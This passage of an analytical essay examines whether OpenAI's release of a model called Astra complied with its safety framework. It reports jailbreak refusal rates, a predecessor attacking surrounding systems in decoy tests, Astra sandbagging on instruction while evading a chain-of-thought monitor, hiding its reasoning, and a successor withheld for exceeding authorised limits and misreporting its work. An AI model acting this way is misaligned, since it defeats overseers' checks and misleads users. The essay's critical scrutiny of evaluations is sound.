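Some outsiders welcomed the slowdown. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, and doesn't require a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the effort was legitimate but expected its length and strength to depend partly on market pressure. Four days before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Anthropic had said that its models needed no such pause if the company followed the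 safeguards in its latest report.

### Whether Astra's safeguards were good enough

The release on 3 September complied with the framework if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI judged that they did, and supported this partly by comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. OpenAI also modelled tests on the Hugging Face breach, using decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

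These are large improvements, but Sol was only at High, so being much safer than Sol doesn't show that Astra is safe enough for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. To judge that, an outsider would need to know the minimum refusal rate OpenAI had set before it ran the test. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI didn't give one for refusals in its post of 1 September.

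A refusal rate of 91.5% also means the model failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreaks in the test, so a good deal still depends on the other safeguards. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI chose hard cases for its test. OpenAI also uses classifiers to flag dangerous requests, and at launch it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. That limit is probably the most reassuring part of the release because it doesn't depend on the model refusing.

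OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. On release day, OpenAI disclosed in the system card and its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, which could make this monitoring less reliable.

In one experiment that bears directly on thresholds, OpenAI told Astra to *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose, on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

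A drop of 16 points would lower the hypothetical model's score from 74% to 58%, below its 70% threshold. A model that sandbagged like this unprompted would get a false pass without anyone at the company overriding the threshold. But Astra was instructed to sandbag, and OpenAI doesn't report that it did so unprompted. Sandbagging also makes a model look less capable, so it doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. The finding matters more for the levels Astra didn't reach, such as High in AI self-improvement.

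The UK's AI Security Institute also examined Astra and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring. The institute ran out of time for tests in which the model takes a series of actions, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice. OpenAI's framework promises outside evaluation only "when available and feasible", so OpenAI didn't break the framework by releasing the model before the institute had finished.

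### What OpenAI published about Astra's results

For biology, the card comes close to what an outsider needs. OpenAI gives its indicative thresholds next to Astra's scores, including these three:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
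| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the result depended on how refusals were scored. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the threshold. It declined to answer another 16 fully, and OpenAI counted those as successes because a model that refuses may still know the answer, which raised the score above the threshold. OpenAI had used this stricter method for earlier models too. It found Astra above the threshold on three of its four tests for High and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution.

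OpenAI also changed its tests for the Critical threshold in biology while it was assessing Astra. It retired two of its three tests and added three new ones, and Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests in the new set. Such a change could hide a moved threshold. OpenAI addressed this by also publishing Astra's results on the two retired tests, so readers can check whether the old set would have led to a different decision. Anthropic could have done the same when it replaced its placeholder tasks.

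Six days after the release, OpenAI used the card's changelog to qualify its claims about Astra's behaviour. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and explained how the decoy tests related to the model's training. That information would have been more useful on 3 September, when customers were deciding whether to trust the model. Still, OpenAI dated and described the change, unlike the companies that Zhu found replacing framework files without changing the label.

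On the published evidence, Astra's release was not an override. OpenAI found that the model had reached the Critical threshold, said so publicly, and released it under a rule that allowed release with sufficient safeguards. The rule was weak because OpenAI had never defined which safeguards would be sufficient at Critical, and had to decide that when the model was already finished and awaiting release. OpenAI had also predicted, but not promised, that it would update the framework before a model reached this threshold, and it did not. When the new framework appears, it will be worth checking whether a model with Astra's abilities would still count as Critical.

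### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month later, OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it on 28 September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

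According to Jain, a persistent model gets more done than a lazy one that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle, but it is also more likely to do something nobody authorised. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it was less lazy than earlier models, an improvement customers would have noticed.

This case is the best evidence in the set that a safety standard can stop a release. It is more persuasive because the model missed the standard only narrowly, and a company under pressure could more easily have convinced itself to accept a narrow miss than a bad failure. OpenAI was still holding the model back in November.

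But in the press reports OpenAI didn't say what the bar was, how far the model fell short, or whether anyone had fixed the bar before the test. If staff decided the model wasn't good enough only after seeing the results, they may have made a wise decision without applying a threshold. Outsiders can't look the bar up in the 2025 framework either, because staying within authorised limits isn't one of the dangerous capabilities it sets levels for.

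Holding back the update was probably easier for OpenAI than withholding the original Astra would have been. OpenAI already had a strong model on the market, and after a summer of incidents it had good commercial reasons not to release a model that might exceed its authority. A company that holds back an update might still release a flagship with the same fault. To make the case more informative, OpenAI could publish the test, the minimum score and the date it set that score, and then report the result for whichever version it eventually releases.

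### Overrides that nobody has found

These seven cases can't show how often companies override thresholds, because nobody outside the companies knows how many results reached a threshold. The sample is also biased, since each case left evidence that somebody could notice.

Journalists could see that Gemini's report was missing. The Midas Project could compare a published rule with a published classification. Kokotajlo knew about the test in India because he had worked at OpenAI. But if a company had rerun a biology test until the model passed, or raised an unpublished threshold from 70% to 80%, its model report would have looked normal. Outsiders would have had nothing to compare it with, and the few employees who knew might have thought the change was reasonable.

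Suppose companies made ten minor overrides and ten serious ones, and that half of the minor ones became public but only one of the serious ones did. The public would know about five minor overrides and one serious one. People would reasonably conclude that overrides are usually harmless, although half were serious.

A clean public record is weak evidence that a company has never overridden a threshold. If each override has a 10% chance of becoming public, a company that has made five still has a 59% chance that none is known.

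The sample can also make companies look worse than they are. Reporters don't write about a model that stayed below every threshold, or one that reached a threshold and had its misuse filter in place on time. Such cases could outnumber the disputed ones. GPT-6.1 Astra became news only because withholding a major model is unusual.

The number of known cases is not a sound basis for comparing companies. Five of the seven involve OpenAI's models, but OpenAI has published a detailed framework and long system cards, which give critics more to check. The cases do show that the delay before disclosure varied widely. The public learned of OpenAI's doubts about Astra within a day, but learned of Microsoft's test in India only after more than a year.

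### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Employees know about some decisions that are never made public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

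Mills doesn't report that either company overrode a threshold. Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article can't show what most staff think. It shows that people close to these decisions expect pressure to release models they consider unsafe. OpenAI's own results support some of their technical concerns. Sources told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. OpenAI found that Astra could hide its reasoning when instructed to, and that in one test, information about the monitor was enough to make it write down less of its reasoning.

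OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. A model kept internal has no release decision, so it can't have a threshold override as defined here. A company's override rate could therefore fall to zero while its employees used a more dangerous model every day. The Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's framework partly addresses this because it also covers important agents that only employees use.

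Some people also suggest a middle course, in which a company keeps its best model to itself and gives customers access through products for business, science or mathematics. A safety framework would then have to specify whether selling a model's work counts as releasing the model. Without that rule, the company could decide that the framework didn't cover any of these products.
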